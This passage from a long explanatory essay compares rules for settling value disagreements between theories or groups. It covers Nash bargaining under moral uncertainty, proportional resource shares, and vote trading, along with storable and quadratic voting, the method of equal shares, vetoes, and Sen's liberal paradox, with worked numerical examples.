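Without some form of normalisation, a group can gain by claiming enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who is almost certain that they should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save a child's life, but who has a tiny credence in a religion on which a different charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life, the credence-weighted sum favours the religious charity. Similarly, a view with a weight of one in a thousand can outweigh all the others if its supporters claim that more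 than a thousand times as much is at stake.

Under Nash's rule, multiplying all of a view's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option wins. But the view's supporters can still gain by exaggerating how much one issue matters to them compared with another.

But ignoring stakes also seems wrong. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and you only slightly prefer the taste. It seems sensible to give up meat. If we normalised this decision by itself, each view would score its best option 1 and its worst 0, which would hide the difference in stakes. To see that the issue matters more on one view, we have to compare it with the other issues that view takes a position on.

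### One person with several moral theories

Much of the work on these rules concerns a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The mathematics is the same, except that the person's confidence in each theory replaces a group's power. The most popular approach, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, is the weighted sum. Under a rival approach, *my favourite theory*, the person follows whichever theory they find most likely.

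Nick Bostrom and others suggested a *moral parliament*, in which imaginary delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to a person's confidence in it. The delegates decide through some mixture of bargaining and voting. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord propose proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Because every vote raises an option's chance of winning, even a small faction has something to trade.

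Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tested what happens if the delegates only bargain and Nash's rule selects the outcome. One difficulty is setting the default, meaning what happens if bargaining fails. Two real groups have one, but there is no fact about what would happen if a person's utilitarian side failed to agree with their Kantian side. They consider several stand-ins, including the worst available outcome according to each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the person's confidence in it. They suggest choosing whichever gives the most plausible results. Real groups can't choose their default this way, so their problem is better defined, but their starting point can be unfair.

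#### Proportional shares

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Suppose each theory implies that a dollar for its own cause does five times as much good as a dollar for the other. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health, the total good, weighted by her confidence in each theory, is 260 + 0.8*h*, so to maximize it she should give everything to health. Lloyd finds it more intuitive to split the money 60:40.

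His solution is to treat each theory as the owner of a share of her resources. These imaginary owners can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. The banker's two theories have nothing to trade, so the split stays at 60:40. In another of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen must decide how to use her working life as well as her money. One theory implies that climate research needs her labour, and the other that global health needs her donations. The two owners might swap working hours for money, so that she spends more of her career on climate research but gives everything she earns to global health.

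Plant (2022) had described a similar kind of internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*, with resources divided according to confidence in each view. Some philanthropists already do something like this; Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that divides its money among several "worldviews".

Giving each theory its share can go badly wrong when the theories' projects interfere with each other. In one of the paper's cases, Jane is torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Suppose each programme is worth 10 on the theory that supports it and −10 on the other, while malaria nets are worth 3 on both. Nash's rule then puts all her savings into nets. This is the same kind of compromise as Rebecca and Christopher's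 donation to Oxfam, but between two theories considered by one person.

Ownership also avoids the odd way Nash's rule penalises caution. Suppose the banker's health theory values a share of the money at its square root, so that a guaranteed 36 per cent is as good on that theory as a 60 per cent chance of everything. If the default is a lottery for control of the money, Nash's rule cuts the health share from 60 per cent to about half. If the default is the worst outcome on each theory, the formula gives 43 per cent (Lloyd puts this at half too). Lloyd sees no reason why attitudes to risk should affect how much a theory gets. Cautious people often settle for less in real negotiations, but that hardly makes it fair. Owners who can refuse to trade avoid this effect until there is a surplus to divide, when the parties again need a rule. Lloyd uses a rule called Position Maximin instead of Nash's,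 partly because Nash's works only if every theory values gambles at their average utility.

#### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

Nash's rule supports a 60:40 split if both theories are linear, but it equally supports giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a coin weighted 60:40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule, because most people who want to split a donation would not be just as happy to gamble with it. Lloyd isn't sure he shares that intuition.

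The same is true of groups. If views are linear, Bliss would value a 60 per cent chance of all 99 units as much as 59.4 units for certain. Anyone who thinks the certain split is clearly better must have some other reason, such as wanting neither view to disappear.

Some choices can't be split between moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that you could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George in front of it. You have 10 per cent confidence in a theory on which you should push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. If you decide by a lottery weighted by your confidence in each theory, there is a 10 per cent chance that you will kill George. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as if a lottery would follow, and then choose the option that would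 have been most likely to win.

That alternative seems right for George, but between groups, a 40 per cent minority would lose every indivisible choice on which no deal was possible. The lottery at least gives the parties a reason to look for a deal. In another example, blocking one flooded mineshaft would save ten giraffes, and blocking the other would save twenty canaries. Blocking neither would leave six giraffes and twelve canaries alive.

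| Option | Utility if all animals count equally | Utility if a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Coin toss between the two | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft isn't the best option on either theory, but both sides would choose it over the coin toss.

#### One bargain or many

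Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the result depends on how many decisions the parties consider at once. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on local homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, under which how she spends the money matters most, and a common-sense theory, under which not killing matters most.

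| Combination | Utility on the utilitarian theory | Utility on the common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each one, which has an average value of 0 under both theories. If she applies it to both decisions together, she follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory, and the result is worth 9 under both.

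No one can plan their whole life at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that any way of bundling decisions will be arbitrary. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant reply that the options should be whatever plans a person can decide on now, and Jenny could easily decide both matters together. They add that a weighted sum has the same problem if its utilities are normalised separately for each decision.

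Jenny's case shows why people negotiating between groups should settle as many issues together as they can handle, because settling them one at a time can lose most of the possible gains.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that Nash bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. Their published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better. Nash's rule looks stronger for settling disputes between groups than for guiding one person, because groups have a real default and no obligation to choose as a single rational mind would.

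### When the alternative is a fight

Owning resources protects a minority only if the other side respects its ownership. Tomasik considers factions that would fight for control of everything if they didn't reach an agreement, so each side's starting point for bargaining is its chance of winning. He thinks that chance will depend roughly on the side's money, technology, political support and potential for growth.

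His deep ecologists and animal welfarists each value total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. To show how they might bargain, he assumes a curve of possible compromises on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 if the welfarists get *w*. Here is what Nash's rule with equal weights selects for different defaults:

| Default | Welfarists without a deal | Ecologists without a deal | Welfarists with a deal | Ecologists with a deal |
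|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds in a fight | 50 | 50 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Ecologists have an 80% chance | 20 | 80 | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Ecologists have a 95% chance | 5 | 95 | 14.7 | 97.8 |
| A fight would ruin both sides | 0 | 0 | 57.7 | 66.7 |

Both sides gain in every row, and the weaker side often gains more. Although the possible compromises are the same in every row, the welfarists' result ranges from 14.7 to 60.8 depending on what would happen without a deal. At 95 to 5, a rule that treats the two sides' gains symmetrically nearly triples what the welfarists get, but still leaves them with less than a sixth of what they want.

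The last row shows that a weak side does much better if fighting would be a disaster for its rival too, because a side that is desperate to avoid the default will concede almost anything else. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, even a view with a weight of just 1 per cent can fully determine the outcome. Suppose there are two options, and on the minority view the worse one is no better than the default. The minority view's preferred option is chosen outright if, on the majority view, it beats the default by more than 99 times the difference in value between the two options. This gives a party an incentive to make the default worse for the other side, which it can do through threats.

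Bargaining strength also depends on what each side can offer. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning control, while the other wants only staples. If neither minds risk and fighting wastes no resources, they gain nothing by splitting the resources two to one instead of fighting. But suppose the staple faction could fit paperclips inside its staples, producing half as many paperclips as the same resources would if used only for paperclips. Nash's rule would then raise the staple faction's share of resources from a third to a half. The paperclip faction would also be better off, with three quarters of the paperclips it could make from all the resources instead of two thirds.

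Tomasik concludes that compromise favours the powerful. This is hard to dispute as a prediction when nobody can enforce a different outcome, but it doesn't make the starting point fair. A third party that can guarantee each side a minimum holding changes what each gets if they fail to agree, and this can help the weaker side more than any argument about bargaining axioms.

### When to bargain

Power changes over time, so the date of a negotiation can matter as much as the rule. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not want its supporters to settle early for small concessions. He compares them to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Those who hold out may be overestimating their prospects. Groupon, an online discount company, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

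In principle, both sides can take expected changes in their power into account. Tomasik imagines a farmer who still supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. A compromise based on each side's power over the future would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because the farmer's side has so little chance of prevailing. This approach works less well when the sides disagree about which of them will grow.

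People's wants can change too. Forethought points out that many people might be easy to satisfy if they bargained today, but not once they are so rich that their only unmet wants are linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last.

Suppose the Local group values the home unit at 100 and each of the 99 distant units at 1, and bargains with a single linear group that values every unit at 1. Nobody owns anything yet, and both groups get zero if they fail to agree. If the Local group gets the home unit and *x* distant units, the Nash product with equal weights is (100 + *x*)(99 − *x*). The product is largest when *x* is zero, so the linear group gets all 99 distant units.

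Now suppose they wait until the Local group already has the home unit. The Local group then gains only *x* from an agreement, so the product is *x*(99 − *x*), and each group gets 49.5 distant units. The rule, the weights and both groups' values are the same as before, but the linear group gets half as much because of the delay.

A group with linear values should therefore want to bargain while other people still have urgent wants that it can help satisfy, but those people would do better to satisfy their wants first and bargain afterwards. The two sides will also have to bargain over the timing. If the Local group might lose the home unit, it may prefer to agree early and accept fewer distant units in return for securing the one it cares about most.

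## Keeping minority values from being outvoted

Under a bargaining rule, a small group gets something because it can refuse to sign. If the parties vote instead and the result binds everyone, the losing side can't refuse. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal that would benefit 51 of them by 1 each and harm the other 49 by 10 each. It passes by 51 votes to 49, although the losses total 490 and the gains only 51. The ballots record which side each person takes but not how much the issue matters to them (*intensity*).

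Adding up the numbers assumes that everyone's gains and losses are on the same scale, but the result looks bad even without that assumption. Suppose the numbers are dollars. The 49 could each offer $2 if the others dropped the proposal, which would give each of the 51 about $1.92 instead of the $1 they stood to gain. Everyone would prefer this to the proposal, but a simple vote gives them no way to agree to it. (A majority that could charge for dropping proposals would also have a reason to invent harmful ones.)

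The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this "problem of intensity" in 1956. According to *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017), he thought an intense minority should be able to defeat an indifferent majority, but saw no realistic way to arrange it, partly because nobody can observe how strongly other people feel.

### A ban that costs the majority nothing

Forethought worries about the same problem in the far future. A majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. This could prevent the best futures even if power were widely shared.

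In the three-group example, the Local group owned 60 per cent of every unit. If each group's share of ownership were a share of votes instead, and a majority decided what happened to all 100 units, the Local group could vote itself the home unit. It could also forbid anyone to use the other 99 units if its members felt slightly uneasy about strange beings in distant galaxies.

When the groups owned their units, the Local group had to buy the rest of the home unit from Bliss and Wisdom. With a majority of the votes, it can get the home unit without their agreement, so they have nothing to sell. The Local group does about as well as it did by trading, while Bliss and Wisdom go from up to 99 units between them to none.

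### What May and Arrow proved

Kenneth May's 1952 theorem is the best-known formal argument for majority rule. It applies when voters choose between two options and each voter either prefers one or is indifferent. May showed that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind. The last condition means that if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, it wins outright.

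This is a strong argument for majority rule when ballots record only which option people prefer. It doesn't show that the majority's choice is better for the voters as a whole, because someone who would lose 10 fills in the same ballot as someone who would lose 1. A rule that lets people put more votes on the issues they care about uses extra information, so May's theorem doesn't rule it out, and it can still treat all voters alike. We may also have good reasons to treat the options differently, as constitutional rights do by making some laws harder to pass than to block.

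Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns choices among three or more options. He looked for a rule that would turn the rankings of two or more people into one collective ranking, and asked that it meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the collective ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
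- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all four. Majority voting fails the first, because a majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. (The third condition has the same name as one of Nash's, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Nash's concerns which options are available in a bargain.)

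Arrow's theorem shows that any voting rule based on rankings alone must violate at least one of the four conditions. It doesn't imply that every voting rule is equally arbitrary, or that minorities must lose. The weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using intensities, but it needs a common scale for them. Peters notes that most voting theory has stuck to rankings to avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. Theorists have also worried that voters might not know how strongly they feel, or might lie about it. Several remedies for minorities therefore make people show that they care about one issue by giving up influence over another.

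### Trading votes

Legislators have long traded votes, a practice known as *logrolling*. Suppose three groups of equal size each want a different project, and each group would gain 10 from its own project and lose 3 from each of the others. If the projects are voted on separately, each is defeated two to one. If the groups agree to vote for all three, each group gains 10 and loses 6, which leaves it 4 better off.

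But two of the groups can do better by trading only with each other. If only their projects pass, each of the two gets 7 and the third group loses 6. So vote trading can help a minority that others need as a partner, but it can also harm a minority whose votes they don't need.

It can even make everyone worse off. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, set out a famous example that William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973. Three voters consider six proposals, with these gains and losses if each one passes:

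| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Y | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| W | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Z | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| T | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| V | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter ends up with a total of 2. But voters 2 and 3 can gain by swapping votes. Voter 2 agrees to vote against X, which voter 3 hates, and in return voter 3 votes against Y, which voter 2 hates. Both proposals then fail. Voters 2 and 3 each lose 2 but avoid a loss of 4, while voter 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6. The other two pairs then make similar trades.

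| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade over X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade over W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade over T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade benefits the two people who make it, but each pair ignores the effect on the person left out, so all the proposals fail and everyone ends up with less than they started with.

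*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) develops a more hopeful theory. It calls an allocation of votes *stable* if no group of voters can all gain by trading further, and proves that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. If groups of any size can trade, the outcome of a stable allocation is Pareto optimal. In Riker and Brams's example, all three voters would agree to reverse their trades, although nothing would stop them from starting again.

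Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. If one voter holds a majority of the votes on every issue, the allocation is stable because nobody can offer that voter anything. Trading also doesn't always lead to the *Condorcet winner*, an outcome that a majority prefers to every other. If there is one, it is the outcome that issue-by-issue majority voting would have produced without any trades, so a minority may be glad to avoid it.

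Casella and Palfrey also tested their theory in the laboratory. Casella and Macé report that more than two thirds of the final vote allocations were stable, and that people tended to collect votes on the issues they cared about most. But people also made many trades that changed no result. In other experiments that Casella and Macé review, people voted for each other's proposals in the hope that others would return the favour. They cooperated only partly, and earlier proposals passed more often than later ones, so whoever chose the order could take advantage of this.

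Even perfect vote trading would not help a minority that loses every vote, because its votes never change the result and nobody has a reason to want them. Letting people sell their votes for money doesn't solve this, for the same reason. Casella and Sanchez cite a theoretical finding that, in a large electorate, a competitive market for votes leads to lower total welfare than majority voting with no market.

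Vote trading works better if each extra vote shifts the outcome a little. In a model that Casella and Macé describe, trading votes for money under such a *power-sharing* system leaves nobody worse off on average. A laboratory test confirmed overall gains, though some participants lost in the long run. Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting is similar in that each extra vote slightly raises an option's chance of winning.

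### Storable votes

A minority with nothing to trade can still benefit if voters can move their own votes from one issue to another. Under *storable votes*, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, everyone gets the same number of votes and decides how many to cast on each of several yes-or-no questions.

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives the example of 55 people who want three proposals to pass and 45 who want all three to fail.

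| Proposal | Value to each of the 55 if it passes | Value to each of the 45 if it fails | Total for the 55 | Total for the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under majority rule, all three proposals pass. The total value is 330, and the minority gets none of it. If the third proposal failed, the total would be 410. But the majority would never give up that proposal in exchange for votes, because it already wins every vote.

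Now suppose everyone has six votes to spread over the three proposals. If people cast them in proportion to how much they care, the vote totals match the last two columns of the table, and the minority wins on the third proposal. The minority might instead put all 270 of its votes on one proposal. The majority has 330 votes and could win if it guessed which proposal that was, but it would need more than 810 to be sure of winning on all three.

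If people can freely divide their votes among *T* issues, the majority can't defend every issue at once against a united minority that makes up more than 1/(*T* + 1) of the voters. With three issues, the threshold is a quarter. A minority above the threshold has a chance of winning at least one issue, but it can still lose them all if the majority correctly guesses how it will divide its votes.

#### The laboratory test

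Casella and colleagues tried storable votes with 167 students at three American universities, in 11 sessions. In most sessions, three students who opposed every proposal faced two who supported every one; in one session, five faced four. The students voted on two proposals in a row, and each had one regular vote per proposal plus two bonus votes to use whenever they liked. A computer gave each student a random value from 1 to 100 for winning each vote, and the researchers paid them according to the values of the votes they won.

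Under ordinary majority rule, the minority would have won nothing. With storable votes, in sessions where everyone on the same side had the same values, the minority won 22–26 per cent of decisions, and its members earned 32–44 per cent as much from them as majority members. When people on the same side had different values, the minority of two won only about 15 per cent of decisions and earned 16–20 per cent as much.

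The researchers measured how much of the possible gain in total value, from random decisions to ideal ones, storable votes captured. When members of each side shared the same values, storable votes captured 2 percentage points more of that gain than majority rule would have. When values differed within a side, storable votes captured 10 points less. Theory had predicted 7 points more in the first case and 9 points less in the second.

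Storable votes therefore gave the minority real influence, but did not reliably raise the total. The results are more encouraging for groups that share a value system, because their members probably have similar priorities. Animal welfarists, for example, are likely to agree that a vote on factory farming matters more than one on parking.

#### Where storable votes fail

A small minority may still lose everything. In the laboratory game, theory implies that a united minority needs at least 40 per cent of the voters to have any chance against a united majority that plays well, because there are only two proposals and nobody can move their regular votes. The minority members must also coordinate, because if everyone spreads their bonus votes evenly, the results are the same as under majority rule, and one person switching strategy may not change them.

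The majority may also control the agenda. It could wait until the minority had used up its votes defeating a ban, and then propose the same ban again. Storable votes work better if everyone knows the full list of issues in advance and nobody can add to it.

In a large electorate, voters usually do best to put all their movable votes on their top priority, so the system can be very simple. Each person gets one regular vote on each of *k* proposals and a single bonus vote. Suppose the bonus vote is worth *θ* regular votes, a voter's average intensity is *E*, and their highest intensity is *H* on average. Casella and Sanchez explain that, under certain assumptions, the expected gain over random decisions is

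(*kE* + *θH*) / ((*k* + *θ*)*E*)

times as large as under majority rule. With four proposals, a bonus vote worth one regular vote, and intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, *E* is 0.5 and *H* is 0.8. The formula gives 1.12, so the gain over random decisions is 12 per cent larger.

This calculation assumes that voters' values are independent of each other and that every proposal is as likely to be popular as unpopular. Nobody in the model belongs to a permanent minority, so the 12 per cent is an estimate of what ordinary voters gain from shifting votes to their priorities. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used field data to estimate how a bonus vote would affect minorities. A minority with particularly intense preferences had a 15–30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare rose in 85–95 per cent of the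 cases where it won.

### Quadratic voting

One drawback of storable votes is that people may put all their votes on one issue, even if they care almost as much about another. *Quadratic voting* discourages this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on the same issue. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and *v* votes take *v*².

In the original version, people buy votes with money, and the organiser shares out the proceeds. Suppose you value winning at *x*, and think that each vote you buy raises your side's chance of winning by *p*. Another vote is then worth *px* to you. If *v* votes cost *κv*², where *κ* sets the price, the next vote costs about 2*κv*. You should keep buying until the cost equals the benefit, at which point

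*v* = *px*/(2*κ*).

If everyone has the same estimate of *p*, each person buys votes in proportion to how much they care. In the vote of 51 against 49, each member of the minority would buy ten times as many votes as each member of the majority and pay 100 times as much. The minority would win by a ratio of 490 votes to 51, whatever the price of a vote.

People can also vote this way with equal budgets of credits instead of money. Suppose each of the 55 and 45 people in the earlier example has 14 credits. Members of the majority can cast three votes on the first proposal, two on the second and one on the third, using 9 + 4 + 1 credits. Members of the minority can do the reverse. The totals are the same as with six storable votes, so the third proposal fails. But someone who put all 14 credits on one proposal would get fewer than four votes, compared with six under storable votes.

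*Voting Squared* (2015) argues that quadratic voting would solve the tyranny of the majority, and that older remedies such as supermajority rules and court-protected rights have caused gridlock or corruption. Casella and Macé report a laboratory experiment by Goeree and Zhang in which quadratic voting produced significantly more total value than majority rule. Once participants had enough experience, 90 per cent of groups chose it over majority voting. Most of the benefit went to people with moderate preferences, who gained from the redistribution of payments for votes. They also tended to buy too many votes, while people with extreme preferences bought too few.

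It may work less well in real elections. If people disagree about how likely their votes are to matter, their votes no longer show how much they care. If the price is too high in a large electorate, people will buy hardly any votes, and the few they buy may have little to do with the chance of changing the result. If the price is low and people pay with money, the rich can outbid the poor.

Groups can also cheat by sharing the cost. One person who casts ten votes pays 100, but ten people who cast one vote each pay only 10 in total. A well-organised group could therefore get its mildest supporters to vote as if they cared deeply. This might be a small minority's only way to compete, but large groups can do it too.

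### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested simplified versions of both systems on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The four questions concerned bilingual teaching, police checks on immigration status, teachers' tenure, and whether voters should have to approve very large public projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the questions according to how important each was to them.

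After data cleaning, the sample included 306 people who used storable votes, with one bonus vote each, and 313 who used a form of quadratic voting. The quadratic voting group could vote on all four questions with a weight of 1 each, on three with 1.2 each, on two with 1.5 each, or on one with 2.

Neither system changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each group, and repeated this under four assumptions about how people would vote. Here are the averages:

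| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which the minority won at least one vote | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain over random decisions, majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible gain over random decisions, new system | 85% | 98% |

Storable votes and quadratic voting both did better than majority rule on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. But in the simulations that used people's actual votes, total welfare fell in 28 per cent of those where a minority won under storable votes, and in 36 per cent under quadratic voting.

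These results are only weak evidence about small minorities. The immigration question was nearly tied, with 129 votes against and 125 in favour in the storable votes group, so a winning minority was often just under half of the voters. In the quadratic voting group, 40 per cent of people put everything on a single question, though in theory only 24 per cent should have. This suggests that many people found it hard to divide their influence well.

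The measure of welfare gave everyone 100 points, so someone who cared desperately about all four questions counted no more than someone who barely cared about any of them. Voting with a fixed budget of credits has the same limitation. It prevents people from gaining influence by claiming enormous stakes, but it hides real differences in how much is at stake. If the 49 people in the first example stood to lose 10 on every issue, while the 51 stood to gain 1, equal budgets would treat each person's stakes as equal.

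### Proportional rules

When a decision can be split, as in choosing several projects or dividing a budget, a group can give each side a share proportional to its size.

One standard for such rules is *justified representation*. Suppose *n* voters are choosing *k* projects that all cost the same, and each voter approves as many as they like. If at least *n*/*k* voters all approve the same project, at least one of them must get a project they approve. Under a stronger version, if at least *ℓn*/*k* voters all approve the same *ℓ* projects, at least one of them must get at least *ℓ* projects they approve.

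The *method of equal shares* meets this stronger standard. It gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve. A project wins if its supporters can afford it together. They split the cost as equally as their remaining money allows. At each step, the method picks the project that costs its supporters least per person.

Suppose 100 voters have a budget of $100,000, and every project costs $20,000. Sixty voters approve the same five projects, and the other 40 approve five different ones. If the organiser funds the most popular projects first, as many cities do, the 60 get all five of theirs and the 40 get none. With equal shares, each voter has $1,000 to spend on projects they approve. A project costs about $333 each when 60 voters split it and $500 each when 40 do, so the majority can fund three projects and the minority two.

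This 60:40 split matches the one that Bliss and Wisdom reached by owning units, because, like unit owners, voters with their own share of the budget don't need to win a majority.

In 2023, Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used equal shares for *participatory budgeting*, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. In Aarau, equal shares funded more projects than the usual rule would have funded from the same ballots and money. This is promising, but the usual rule tends to pick expensive projects that many people like, so replacing it will often fund more projects even if no distinct minority benefits. People might also have voted differently under the usual rule.

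Equal shares can't help a minority that is too small to afford anything. In the example, ten voters would have $10,000 between them, half the price of a project. The method also can't divide a yes-or-no question, such as whether to ban something. Simple approval ballots also give mild supporters as much influence as passionate ones.

A deeper problem is that approval ballots don't let voters object to a project. If two groups held the opposing views about creating people that Jane was divided between, equal shares might fund a fertility programme for one and contraception for the other, and the two would cancel out. Proportional rules work best when supporters of each view are indifferent to the other's projects, as with Bliss and Wisdom.

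### Rights and vetoes

A right removes a decision from the majority's control. If the Bliss group has a right to use its 24 units as it likes, nobody can outvote it, and it doesn't have to prove how much it cares. A *veto* goes further by letting one group block a collective decision.

Vetoes and unanimity rules protect people with trivial objections as well as serious ones. If a new road would make 99 people better off by 10 each and one person worse off by 1, a veto lets that person block a total gain of 990, or demand most of it in exchange for consent. Requiring everyone to agree doesn't prevent harmful vote trading either. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) showed that Riker and Brams's paradox can also arise under unanimity rules.

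A *supermajority* rule is a weaker kind of veto. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, 49 voters out of 100 can block it but 30 can't. The rule also favours the status quo, so it helps minorities that want to prevent a change but not those that want to make one. Animal welfarists could use it to stop a new kind of factory farm, but it would make it harder for them to abolish the existing ones.

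### When rights conflict with what everyone wants

People with strong moral views often care a great deal about how others run their own affairs. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that when people care in this way, even very modest rights over one's own affairs can conflict with unanimous preferences.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The Prude thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if the Prude had to read it instead.

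| | The Prude | The Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it |
| Second | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| Worst | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book. If the choice is between the Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the Prude decides, so it's better that nobody does. If the choice is between the Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the Lewd decides, so it's better that he does. It seems to follow that the Lewd should read it. But both would prefer the Prude to read it rather than the Lewd, so every option is worse than one of the others.

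Sen proved that no rule can do all of the following: accept every possible set of individual rankings, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, respect unanimous preferences, and always leave at least one option that no other option beats. The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so replacing majority voting with a better voting method would not remove the conflict.

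#### Can people trade their way out?

An obvious answer is for the Prude and the Lewd to make a deal in which the Prude reads the book and the Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to what would happen if each exercised his right.

This is much like moral trade. Victoria had a right to keep her money and Paul had a right to eat meat, but each cared more about what the other did. If neither had been willing to give up some control over their own conduct, they would have missed an outcome they both preferred.

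A deal avoids the bad outcome if people can trade their rights and trust each other to deliver. But both men have a reason to cheat. The Prude would rather skip the dirty parts, and the Lewd would rather read the book in secret. To enforce the deal, someone would have to watch what they read in private, which the right was supposed to prevent. Sen raised this objection himself, and added that someone who values freedom might not want to make such a contract, even if he would like its result.

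Whether the deal resolves the paradox in principle depends on what a right is. If a right is the freedom to choose, including the freedom to make promises, there is no contradiction, because the two men have used their rights to reach an outcome they both prefer. But if a right means that society must always rank the options in a person's private sphere as that person does, the deal doesn't help. The Prude still prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, so the agreed outcome goes against his ranking on a matter that is supposed to be his own business.

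The first meaning seems more useful for someone drawing up a settlement, because it lets people trade when they want to and protects them when they don't. But the paradox still shows that rights alone can leave everyone with an outcome they like less than another available one. This problem also gets harder to escape as more people are involved. If thousands of Prudes each cared what thousands of Lewds read, all of them would have to join a contract, and each person might hope that the others would keep it while he did as he liked.

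### Choosing between the rules

We can compare the remedies using two proposals in a group of 100 people. The first would make a minority of 10 people lose 20 each and benefit the other 90 by 1 each. The second would make a minority of 45 people lose 1 each and benefit the other 55 by 1 each.

| Rule | Small, intense minority of 10 | Large, mild minority of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Loses | Loses |
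| Vote trading | Wins only if others need its votes on another issue | The same, but others are more likely to need its votes |
| Storable votes | Has a chance if voters can move their votes among at least ten issues | Has a chance with at least two issues |
| Quadratic voting with money | Wins by 200 to 90 | Loses by 45 to 55 |
| Equal shares | Controls 10% of the budget | Controls 45% of the budget |
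| Veto | Wins | Wins |

Quadratic voting with money does the most for the small, intense group, as long as its members can afford the votes and the majority doesn't collude. It doesn't help the large, mild group in this case, and given the numbers it shouldn't, because the proposal does more good than harm. But if the same 45 people lost narrowly on every issue for years, they could reasonably complain even though each result maximised total benefit. Equal shares would address that complaint when the parties can divide what they are deciding about.

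A veto protects both groups, but using it everywhere would let anyone block anything. It makes most sense for losses a minority couldn't recover from, such as a permanent ban on the thing it values most. Storable votes are a poor safeguard against such losses, because even a well-organised minority wins only some of the time.

A group that expects to stay in the minority should check what happens when it loses a vote and whether it can ever undo the result. It should not rely on vote trading unless its votes could decide something that others care about. If the rules let people move votes between issues, it should find out how many issues there will be, who can add more, and whether its members agree on which matter most.

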